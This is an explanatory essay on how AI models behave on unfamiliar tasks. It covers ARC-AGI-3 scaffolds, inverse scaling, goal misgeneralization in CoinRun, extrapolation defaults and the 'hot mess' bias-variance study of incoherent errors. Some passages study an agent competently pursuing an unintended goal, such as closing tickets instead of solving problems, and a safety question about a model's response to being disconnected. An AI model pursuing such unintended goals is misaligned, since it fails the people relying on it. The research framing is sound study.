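Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a scaffold suited to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented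 a shorthand to track the board.

The two scaffolds differ mainly in what the model can remember. In July, the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and cut the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI's scaffold kept the reasoning and summarized the old record, which raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's scaffold with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the official scaffold.

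The standard scaffold handicaps some models more than others, although ARC Prize, according to The Decoder, defends it as fair because conditions are identical for every model. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) gives results for three flagship models in the standard scaffold, and they rank in a different order than in ARC Prize's main list. The table shows both sets of results beside scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and does not have to explore.

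| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, main list | ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% | 49.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% | — |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% | — |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% | — |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.42% | — |

Scores on the games drop sharply between Gemini 4 Argon and the four cheaper models. Inkling 2 Small is less than ten points behind Argon on the older puzzles but about 95 points behind on the games. The scaffold may explain part of that gap if the cheaper models played in the standard one, but Argon's 49.8% in the standard scaffold is still more than eight times the best score among them. The squared score also widens the gap, because an agent that completes a level with four times as many actions as people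 take gets only 6% for it.

### How much of the gap is size?

Readers can infer little about a model's parameter count from a product name such as "Small" or "Flash". For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable, lower-cost model, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest.

The ARC Prize competition gives some reason to doubt that size explains most of the gap. Entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, then saved the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The best entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, far above the small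 models in ARC Prize's main list.

Tufa Labs, which won the competition with 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, had also won a prize at the halfway stage. ARC Prize describes that earlier entry as a small open-source language model that wrote and ran Python code, turning each game into a programming problem. The competition scores come from different sets of games than the main list, and entrants had months to tune their systems to this kind of game. The results show that a good scaffold and extra training can make up for much of what a smaller model seems to lack.

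Even a small model can score fairly well on the older puzzles through training alone. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize lists a lower score, 23.5%, for Beam 1.0, a general-purpose model from Reflection, though the two may have faced different puzzles. The smaller model was presumably trained on puzzles of this type, which would make the test more familiar to it than to Beam.

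The early failures may have come partly from trouble reading the grids, as well as from failing to discover the rules. *DiG-bench* rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. People had needed fewer steps than models in the original games, but not in the text versions. The text versions lost some of the spatial logic, so they may have been easier in other ways. Still, the model could evidently discover rules of roughly this kind once it no longer had to read them off a picture.

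The leading models now score at the ceiling on ARC-AGI-3 in their own scaffolds, so the benchmark can no longer be used to rank them there. Its type of game has also become familiar. The organizers' test games remain unpublished, but any developer can practice on the 25 public ones or invent similar games. A high score in November 2026 therefore shows that a model can handle a new game of a known type, while the same score in March would have been stronger evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar kind of task. ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027 that will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

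### Problems that nobody had solved

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official scaffold on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that an ordinary person can work out in an afternoon. Yet OpenAI notes that the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. The conjecture is that loops can cover every link of a network exactly twice, as long as removing any single link would not split the network.

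A much larger result followed on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore made headway on roughly 9% of them. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

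The model scored only nine percent, but its successful answers were better than every earlier attempt at those problems. It could not have memorized these answers, because they did not exist when it was trained. The results are therefore strong evidence that language models can succeed without recalling a solution.

These figures do not measure how much accuracy drops on unfamiliar problems. Measuring that would require the same model's accuracy on comparable problems with known solutions, and measuring the effect of model size would require a smaller model's results on the same list. Some of the 372 problems may have stayed open because few people had worked on them, so the success rate depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000.

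Such a problem is only partly unfamiliar. The answer is new, and sometimes so is the idea behind it, but models have practiced this form of task many times. The statement to prove is exact, the rules of deduction stay the same, and a proof is either valid or not. Developers can train models on large numbers of solved problems of this form because a computer can mark many of the answers. In terms of distribution shift, the inputs are new, but the right way to respond to them has not changed.

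In the audit-log ticket, by contrast, the task was routine, but the rule was missing and the agent got no signal that its choice was wrong. An agent could be excellent at open problems in mathematics and still have had little practice at noticing a missing rule.

ARC Prize's organizers see more in common between mathematics and their games. According to Faisal, they link the recent proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude, to the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. The link is plausible for the last three, but someone proving a conjecture already knows the goal, and much of the games' difficulty lies in finding one. Sol's results in July fit that distinction, although its scaffold's poor memory accounts for part of the low score.

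### Along the line or above it?

Stronger models clearly succeed more often on unfamiliar tasks, and on some tests the strongest show almost no drop. The evidence that having more parameters causes this is much weaker, because the flagship models of late 2026 also have newer training, more practice with tools, and scaffolds made for them.

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of size, both comparing a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. The larger model's performance dropped less by every measure in the agent environments, but more in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, where familiar rules changed. It was still right more often than the smaller model in both experiments. These results suggest that a larger model starts with higher accuracy, but how much of that advantage it keeps on an unfamiliar task depends on what has changed.

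## What does a model fall back on when its usual answer no longer fits?

A model that gets an unfamiliar task wrong still has to produce something, as it did on the audit-log ticket when it gave the team named in a retired note. A model may give the answer that usually follows such a request, pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training, or make a guess that does fairly well on average. Greater size could strengthen these fallbacks, because a larger model remembers more and acts more skillfully, or weaken them if the model gets better at noticing that something has changed.

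### The usual answer

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models keep giving the usual answer after two functions in the Python programming language swap names. Normally, `len` measures the length of something and `print` displays it. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `len` displays and `print` measures, so the correct way to display the length of x is `len(print(x))`.

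```
len, print = print, len
len(print(x))
```

The usual code, `print(len(x))`, would now display x itself and then crash.

In one study, researchers took 1,000 functions from public code and swapped two built-in names in each. They then compared the probabilities a model assigned to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and to a corrected version. Every model in the main experiment, including the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, assigned the wrong code the higher probability every time.

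Accuracy was therefore zero at every size and could not reveal any effect of size. The researchers instead compared the models by their loss, which also reflects how strongly a model favors the wrong code:

loss = −ln[P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + P(wrong))]

Suppose a small model assigns the wrong code ten times the probability of the correct code, and a large model assigns it 100 times the probability. If each model samples from only these two options, the small model has a loss of ln(11), or about 2.4, and would write the correct code about once in 11 attempts. The large model has a loss of ln(101), or about 4.6, and would write the correct code about once in 101 attempts.

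Loss rose with size in the GPT-3 and OPT families, so the larger models favored the wrong code more strongly. Loss stayed mostly flat in CodeGen, a family trained on code. OpenAI's Codex models improved with size, but there were only two of them. "Size" in this study also covers the amount of training text, which usually grows with the number of parameters.

The researchers also asked chat models of the time to choose between the two programs. Two Anthropic models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and the more capable one did better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time. So the trend already depended on the model family in 2023.

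### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Python test used the format of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks that show inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse on them. *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the organizers offered a grand prize of up to $100,000 but awarded no grand or second prizes, because no entry showed strongly enough that the failure would matter in the real world. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000 each.

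*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) identifies four possible causes of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task. A model may repeat a memorized sequence instead of following instructions, imitate undesirable patterns in its training data, solve an easier task contained in the real one, or follow correct but misleading examples in the prompt. One prize-winning task told the model to redefine π as 462 and then asked for π's first digit. The right answer is 4, but a model that relies on memory will answer 3.

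A related experiment suggests why size can make this worse. James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested how models complete sentences such as "few squirrels gather...". All the models had trouble with "few", and the larger ones did worse. Michaelov told Communications of the ACM that larger models learn more thoroughly that squirrels go with nuts, and that this association outweighs the word "few". He said they probably understand "few" no worse than smaller models do.

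*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 prize tasks, performance fell with size at first but rose again in much larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, every task showed either this U-shape or a flat trend. Having the models write out their reasoning steps turned many of the U-shaped trends into steady improvement. A medium-sized model may have learned a habit without yet learning when to override it. McKenzie also found the reverse pattern, in which performance improved with size and then declined, so a trend among small models is weak evidence about larger ones.

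### Newer tests of old habits

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting results on how a model's size affects what it falls back on. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, showed models examples of the new rules, and counted how often their answers would have been right under the standard rules. Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted as the number of examples grew. The 7B version returned to standard arithmetic more often, and its early progress reversed as the prompt grew longer.

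Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, found the opposite in *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose rules appear on blocks that the player can move. A player who forms the sentence "Wall is You", for example, controls the walls. The researchers wrote 45 situations in which a rule conflicts with ordinary expectations and asked models for the next move. They scored each answer as

ΔP = P(move that the rule requires) − P(move that habit suggests)

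A negative score means that habit won. They gave the models the same rules in plain language and as computer code.

| Family | Parameters | ΔP, plain language | ΔP, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | −0.112 | 0.180 |
| Qwen | 0.6 billion | 0.484 | 0.098 |
| Qwen | 8 billion | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| Qwen | 32 billion | 0.089 | 0.252 |
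| Llama 3 | 1 billion | −0.098 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | −0.157 | 0.223 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | −0.183 | 0.290 |

In all three families, larger models did worse than smaller ones with plain language and better with code. The larger models could evidently apply the rules, but the ordinary words "wall" and "lava" seem to have triggered a habit that the code did not.

The smallest models' scores are harder to believe. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.484 when the rules were in plain language, far above every other model, but only 0.098 when the same rules appeared as code. It probably did not understand the plain-language rules best, and may instead have favored certain direction words that happened to be right, which is a real risk with 45 situations. If so, part of the apparent decline comes from small models scoring well by luck. All the models also had to choose immediately, without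 writing out any reasoning.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models on 30 riddles from the internet and on altered versions, in which a few words are changed to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered each version ten times without extended reasoning. They were right on 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the originals.

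The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the riddle word for word. Three of the nine models show how memory and accuracy were related.

| Model | Riddles recited almost exactly | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |

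Opus, from Anthropic's more capable line, did much better than Haiku on the original riddles and much worse on the altered ones. Across all nine models, an increase of one standard deviation in how well a model remembered a riddle raised its odds of solving the original by 43% and cut its odds of solving the altered version by 24%.

But Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Opus and lost only ten points. A model with stronger memory is more strongly drawn to its default answer, but it can still learn to check whether that answer applies. It is unclear how Gemini learned to do this, and the experiment doesn't link it to model size.

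Some habits come from post-training rather than from the original training text. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) gave models eight kinds of instructions that go against conventions learned in post-training, and leading models often followed the conventions instead. A developer could therefore strengthen or weaken these habits without changing the model's size.

### How common is inverse scaling?

Tests built to provoke a habit cannot show how often it causes errors elsewhere. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found inverse scaling on 7.7% of problems in ordinary benchmarks. On these 115 problems, small Llama models scored 48% to 68% and large ones 41% to 54%. The researchers had selected the problems because small models did better on them, so the size of the gap means little. The paper attributes the effect to prompting rather than a lack of ability,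 since limiting the length of answers could reverse the ranking.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined open models that process both text and images, and found 375 comparisons in which a smaller model beat a larger one, often on tasks that required spatial reasoning across several images. The researchers then asked both models to reason step by step. The smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 comparisons, about a quarter of the total, so written reasoning does not always remove the effect. The larger model moved ahead in 101. Some of these reversals would probably have occurred on any retest, because the comparisons were selected partly on the basis of lucky wins by the smaller model.

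The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. About 9% of all answers were wrong, so this fault occurred in less than 1% of all answers. Most of the questions did not contain an altered puzzle, so this figure does not measure how often models fall for one. An AI judge assigned the causes of the errors, and human annotators did not validate its labels.

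Current models therefore still tend to answer the familiar version of a problem, but the evidence that this tendency grows with size is much weaker. Kelly and colleagues do not report whether larger models did this more often. They do report a different weakness in small models, with the five smallest accounting for 111 of 132 failures to carry out a simple text procedure. In 42 of the 132 failures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different answer.

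### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Written reasoning helped with many of the prize tasks, but longer reasoning can also lead a model to a mistake. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. They varied the length of reasoning by asking for more or less of it, and in a separate setup they collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

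In the simplest task, the researchers told the model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two, but they added irrelevant probability statements or Python code. With little or no reasoning, Opus 4 was almost always right. When they asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. It often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material.

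Setting the length of a model's reasoning gives stronger evidence about the effect of length than comparing answers whose length the model chose. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. But an answer may run long because the reasoning has already gone wrong, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the length. Opus 4 got worse under both methods, so the evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors is stronger for Opus.

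OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the distractions, but familiar wording could mislead it. It was tested on trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. One gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and the task was to say how many rooms there were. Models often recognized the birthday paradox and again fell back on a memorized default, starting a complicated calculation instead of answering the question. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

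Another task involved a mistaken prior, an assumption made before seeing any evidence. Models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. When the prompt included eight or 16 students with their real grades, the predictions still depended mainly on study time, however long the model reasoned.

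On logic puzzles, Opus 4, o3 and R1 were all less accurate in their longer answers. In the longest ones, the models tried one arrangement after another and reconsidered deductions that had been sound. But the results were mixed when the researchers set the answer length, so part of the decline may again be due to models writing more when their attempts were already going wrong.

These faults differ from inverse scaling with model size. Gema and colleagues also tested models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where longer reasoning did little harm. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests also stayed high.

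More reasoning generally helps current models, or at least doesn't hurt them. Kelly and colleagues give credit only when a model answers four related questions correctly on four attempts each. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. For two other Gemini 4 models, extra effort made no measurable difference overall. The questions were not full of distractions like those that misled Opus 4, so longer reasoning may still hurt models on questions that are, though it no longer seems to hurt them in general.

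### A goal that matched only in training

An agent can also carry a skill into a new situation and use it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin, which is its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level but often missed the coin.

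The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. To detect it, they have to measure the agent's skill and its goal separately. A count of collected coins would not distinguish this agent from one that could no longer jump, but its safe arrival at the end of the level shows that it kept its skill.

The failure comes from the training levels, where reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together, so both goals earned the same reward. More levels of that kind cannot separate the two goals, and the problem remained when *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 of them. More varied levels help. In the 2021 experiments, the failure became rarer as more training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over just the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

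These experiments varied the coin's position but not the network's size, so they provide no direct evidence about the effect of size. Size alone probably would not solve the problem, because a larger network gets no extra information about which goal the designers intended, though one of the two goals may be easier for it to learn.

Greater skill could still change how such an agent fails. Suppose two agents both head for the end of the level and never touch the coin on the way. In 100 levels with the coin moved, the weaker agent dies in 50 and reaches the end in 50, while the stronger one dies in five and reaches the end in 95. Both agents fail all 100 levels, but competent pursuit of the wrong goal accounts for half of the weaker agent's failures and 95% of the stronger one's.

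Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can read an instruction to collect the coin, and its training text contains plenty of evidence about what people usually want from a game. A larger model may use that information better. However, the same ambiguity could arise if post-training always rewarded something that merely accompanied the intended result, such as closing a support ticket when the goal was to solve the customer's problem.

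### A safe average

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less familiar, a network's predictions often moved toward a single constant value. That value was close to the best guess the network could make without using the input. The pattern appeared in experiments with eight datasets, several kinds of network and several measures of error. Researchers had once expected neural networks to give erratic and overconfident answers to unfamiliar inputs.

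For training examples with correct answers y₁ to yₙ, this best blind guess is the constant c that minimizes

[loss(c, y₁) + ... + loss(c, yₙ)] ÷ n

If the loss is the squared error, (c − y)², the best constant is the average of the training answers. A network that predicts delivery times would drift toward the average delivery time. If the network assigns probabilities to categories and its loss is the usual negative logarithm, the best constant is the frequency of each category in training. A network trained to sort support tickets, 70% about billing and 30% about technical faults, would drift toward those probabilities.

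A network can drift like this because each layer combines its inputs with fixed numbers that it learned in training. If an unfamiliar input activates the learned features only weakly, the fixed numbers determine most of the output.

The average answer is safe only in the sense that it limits the training loss. In the ticket example, probabilities of 70% and 30% look suitably uncertain. But if 99% of the training tickets had concerned billing, the network would give billing a probability of 99% for a ticket unlike any in its training data, and it would look confident only because those data were lopsided. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest training a network so that the default it drifts toward on unfamiliar inputs is a cautious decision.

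Networks do not always settle on a constant. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a common type of simple network, when very wide, follows a straight line as its inputs move far from the origin. Such a network, predicting delivery time from distance, could give ever longer times for ever greater distances, far beyond its training average. This result concerns inputs with much larger numbers than any in training, while the earlier one concerns inputs such as blurred photographs, which have ordinary numbers in an unfamiliar pattern.

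A language model has no single average answer to give, so its fallback depends on how it was trained to respond to unfamiliar questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) traces this to fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model how to respond. Some fine-tuning examples ask about things the model never learned in its original training. The model learns to imitate the answers in those examples, so it may respond to other unfamiliar questions with specific but unfounded answers or with "I don't know," depending on which the examples contained.

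Size could matter here indirectly, because the same examples can be familiar to a large model and unfamiliar to a small one. Suppose developers fine-tune two models on 1,000 questions with confident answers. If the small model already knows 400 of the answers and the large one knows 900, the fine-tuning trains the small model to guess on 600 questions and the large one on 100. The developers would unintentionally give the models different fallbacks, but could remove much of the difference by choosing the examples separately for each model.

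Current models word their wrong answers differently depending on the developer. Kelly and colleagues found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the failed cases from Anthropic's models, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second AI judge gave lower figures for all three but put them in the same order. This pattern would make sense if fine-tuning shapes the fallback, although the companies' models differ in other ways too. The researchers did not label correct answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge just as often when they are right.

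## Are larger models' errors more erratic or more systematic?

A model that falls back on a memorized answer should repeat the same mistake each time it gets the question, while a model that is guessing should give different answers. The two may fail equally often and still need different remedies. An engineer can find a repeated mistake in testing and correct its cause. Random mistakes are harder to track down, but asking the question several times and combining the answers can remove many of them.

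Whether errors are erratic or systematic also matters in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. Many researchers worry that a very capable system could consistently pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned that consistency and proposed a "hot mess" theory, in which more intelligent agents behave less coherently. If the theory is right, failures of very capable AI should look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal.

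### From a survey to a measurement

The first evidence for the theory was a small survey. Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists, mostly with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, people and institutions. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal explains what something does. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models.

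Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and noted that the six coherence rankings often disagreed. Readers who discussed *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the forum LessWrong objected that the survey measured opinions about coherence, and that people may call a thing coherent just because its behavior is simple, as a thermostat's is. They also objected that the list of organizations may have created a false pattern. People think of famous organizations, and an organization can become famous by being either clever or well coordinated, so the two qualities could seem opposed among famous organizations even if they are unrelated in general.

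One reader also rewrote the argument from an amoeba's point of view. Humans are less coherent than amoebas by the survey's standard, yet they kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. A powerful agent can do great harm without being consistent, so the theory would not be very reassuring even if it were true.

Sohl-Dickstein suggested in a footnote restating the theory in terms of bias and variance, two parts into which statisticians divide error. Three years later, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, did this for language models.

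### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, so it captures the part of the error that recurs on every attempt. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around the average. For squared errors, the two add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

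error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

It is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way, and 1 if the average of all the attempts is exactly right.

A row of numbers can represent an answer to a multiple-choice question, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If there are four options and A is correct, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that chooses B produces (0, 1, 0, 0), and its squared error is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. Any other wrong choice also has a squared error of 2, and the right choice has an error of 0.

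Suppose a model chooses A 40% of the time. Its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, whichever wrong options it chooses. But the split between bias and variance depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If they are all B, the average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), and bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. If they are spread evenly across the other three options, the average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48.

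| | All wrong answers on B | Wrong answers spread over B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Error | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bias² | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two models have the same accuracy, but the second is more erratic, and the measure correctly reflects this. Its scale can mislead, though. Hägele and colleagues describe a value of 1 as meaning that errors are random, but a model that picks among four options at random scores only 0.5 by this calculation. Its average answer gives A just 25%, far from the target, so half of its error counts as bias.

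Statisticians call this squared error the Brier score. For most of their main results, the researchers used a similar split based on KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. With this measure, a model's penalty is −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the right answer.

### What the models had to do

The researchers used five kinds of task.

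| Task | What the models did | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answered graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science | 10 sets of example questions in the prompt, with 3 attempts for each |
| MMLU | Answered 5,700 questions from a broad multiple-choice exam | The same |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixed faults in real software, in 500 tasks | 30 runs |
| Safety questions | Said how they would respond to, for example, a change in their training goals | 30 attempts |
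| Synthetic optimizer | Moved step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function | 4,096 starting points |

The frontier models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI. To compare sizes, the researchers used open model families, mainly Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They ran the experiments in the summer of 2025, so the results predate the flagship models of late 2026.

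The researchers sampled at least 30 answers to each question, because a few answers give a poor estimate of variance. To check that 30 was enough, they collected 100 answers to each GPQA question from o3-mini. Averages over the whole test settled at around 30 answers, but the figures for individual questions did not always settle by then. On GPQA and MMLU, the variance includes both random sampling and any effect of changing the examples in the prompt.

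These tasks vary in difficulty and length, but the researchers did not vary how unfamiliar the tasks were. GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench are public tests in familiar formats. The results therefore apply to unfamiliar situations only if models respond to novelty much as they respond to difficulty.

### Longer reasoning goes with more erratic errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much the models wrote before answering, and software tasks by how many actions the models took. The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with length for every frontier model on every kind of task. When a safety question asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, the model's answer switched between two options on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance.

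A LessWrong commenter called the finding obvious, arguing that everyone makes more random mistakes on harder tasks and that there is no reason to expect a harder task to make a model pursue a wrong goal more consistently. But bias on these tests also includes ordinary misconceptions, which could well become more common as questions get harder, so variance's share of the error did not have to rise.

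Difficulty could still explain the pattern, because models reason longer about harder questions. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question at the median length. On GPQA, the two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. The same was true on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

Another critic suggested that longer attempts end in a wider range of answers because of the nature of the questions, whichever model is answering. A short argument may make only one or two options look right, while a long one can make a plausible case for several.

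This could explain the GPQA result but fits the SWE-bench result less well. The researchers scored software tasks with unit tests, small programs that check one function of the code and either pass or fail, so each test has only one possible wrong result. If short and long runs pass about the same share of tests and the long runs have higher error-incoherence, the short runs must be failing the same tests more consistently. The models' own outputs determined these lengths, so comparing short and long runs cannot show whether length causes erratic errors or results from them.

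The researchers also set the amount of reasoning directly. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So extra reasoning does not generally make errors more erratic. More likely, a model reasons at unusual length when it is unsure, which is also when its answers vary.

### Combining several answers

Averaging several attempts (ensembling) reduces variance but does not change bias. Researchers tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and error-incoherence also fell.

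In the four-option example, averaging four answers cuts the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 when the wrong answers are spread out. Bias² stays at 0.48, so total error falls from 1.2 to 0.66 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. When every wrong answer is B, total error falls only to 0.84.

With enough attempts, a vote among the spread-out answers will almost always pick A, because A gets 40% and no other option gets more than 20%. A vote among the concentrated answers will almost always pick B. Voting therefore removes erratic errors but makes systematic ones almost certain. Voting is also hard to apply to agents, as Hägele and colleagues point out, because many actions are irreversible. For example, a help desk agent that cancels a customer's booking may not be able to restore it.

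### Size has no consistent effect

The study grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were less erratic than those of smaller models on questions that needed little reasoning, but more erratic on questions that needed the most. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. The same pattern appeared on the hardest GPQA questions.

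The paper's appendix reports results for two more families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On MMLU, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and rose slightly in the hardest group. Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise even in the hardest group. These results are less reliable than those for Qwen3 because the grading program could not always read the answers, and trouble with formatting could make a weak model look systematic. The researchers counted an unreadable answer as giving equal probability to every option, so a model that never produced a readable answer would have the same recorded answer every time and an error-incoherence of zero.

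In the Qwen3 experiments, reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did. Larger models reasoned for about as long as smaller ones, so reasoning length does not explain the effect of size.

The synthetic optimizer experiment gave a more regular result. The researchers trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to copy a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each starting point. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was erratic. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably. The networks ran at temperature zero, so "variance" here means differences between starting points, not between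 attempts at the same question as in the other experiments.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects to how the researchers presented these results. The paper's abstract stresses that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM read the experiments as showing that error-incoherence mostly stayed the same or fell with size, and thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise. RobertM also argued that the synthetic networks provide little evidence about dangerous AI, because the small ones missed the target for lack of ability rather than because they were aiming at something else.

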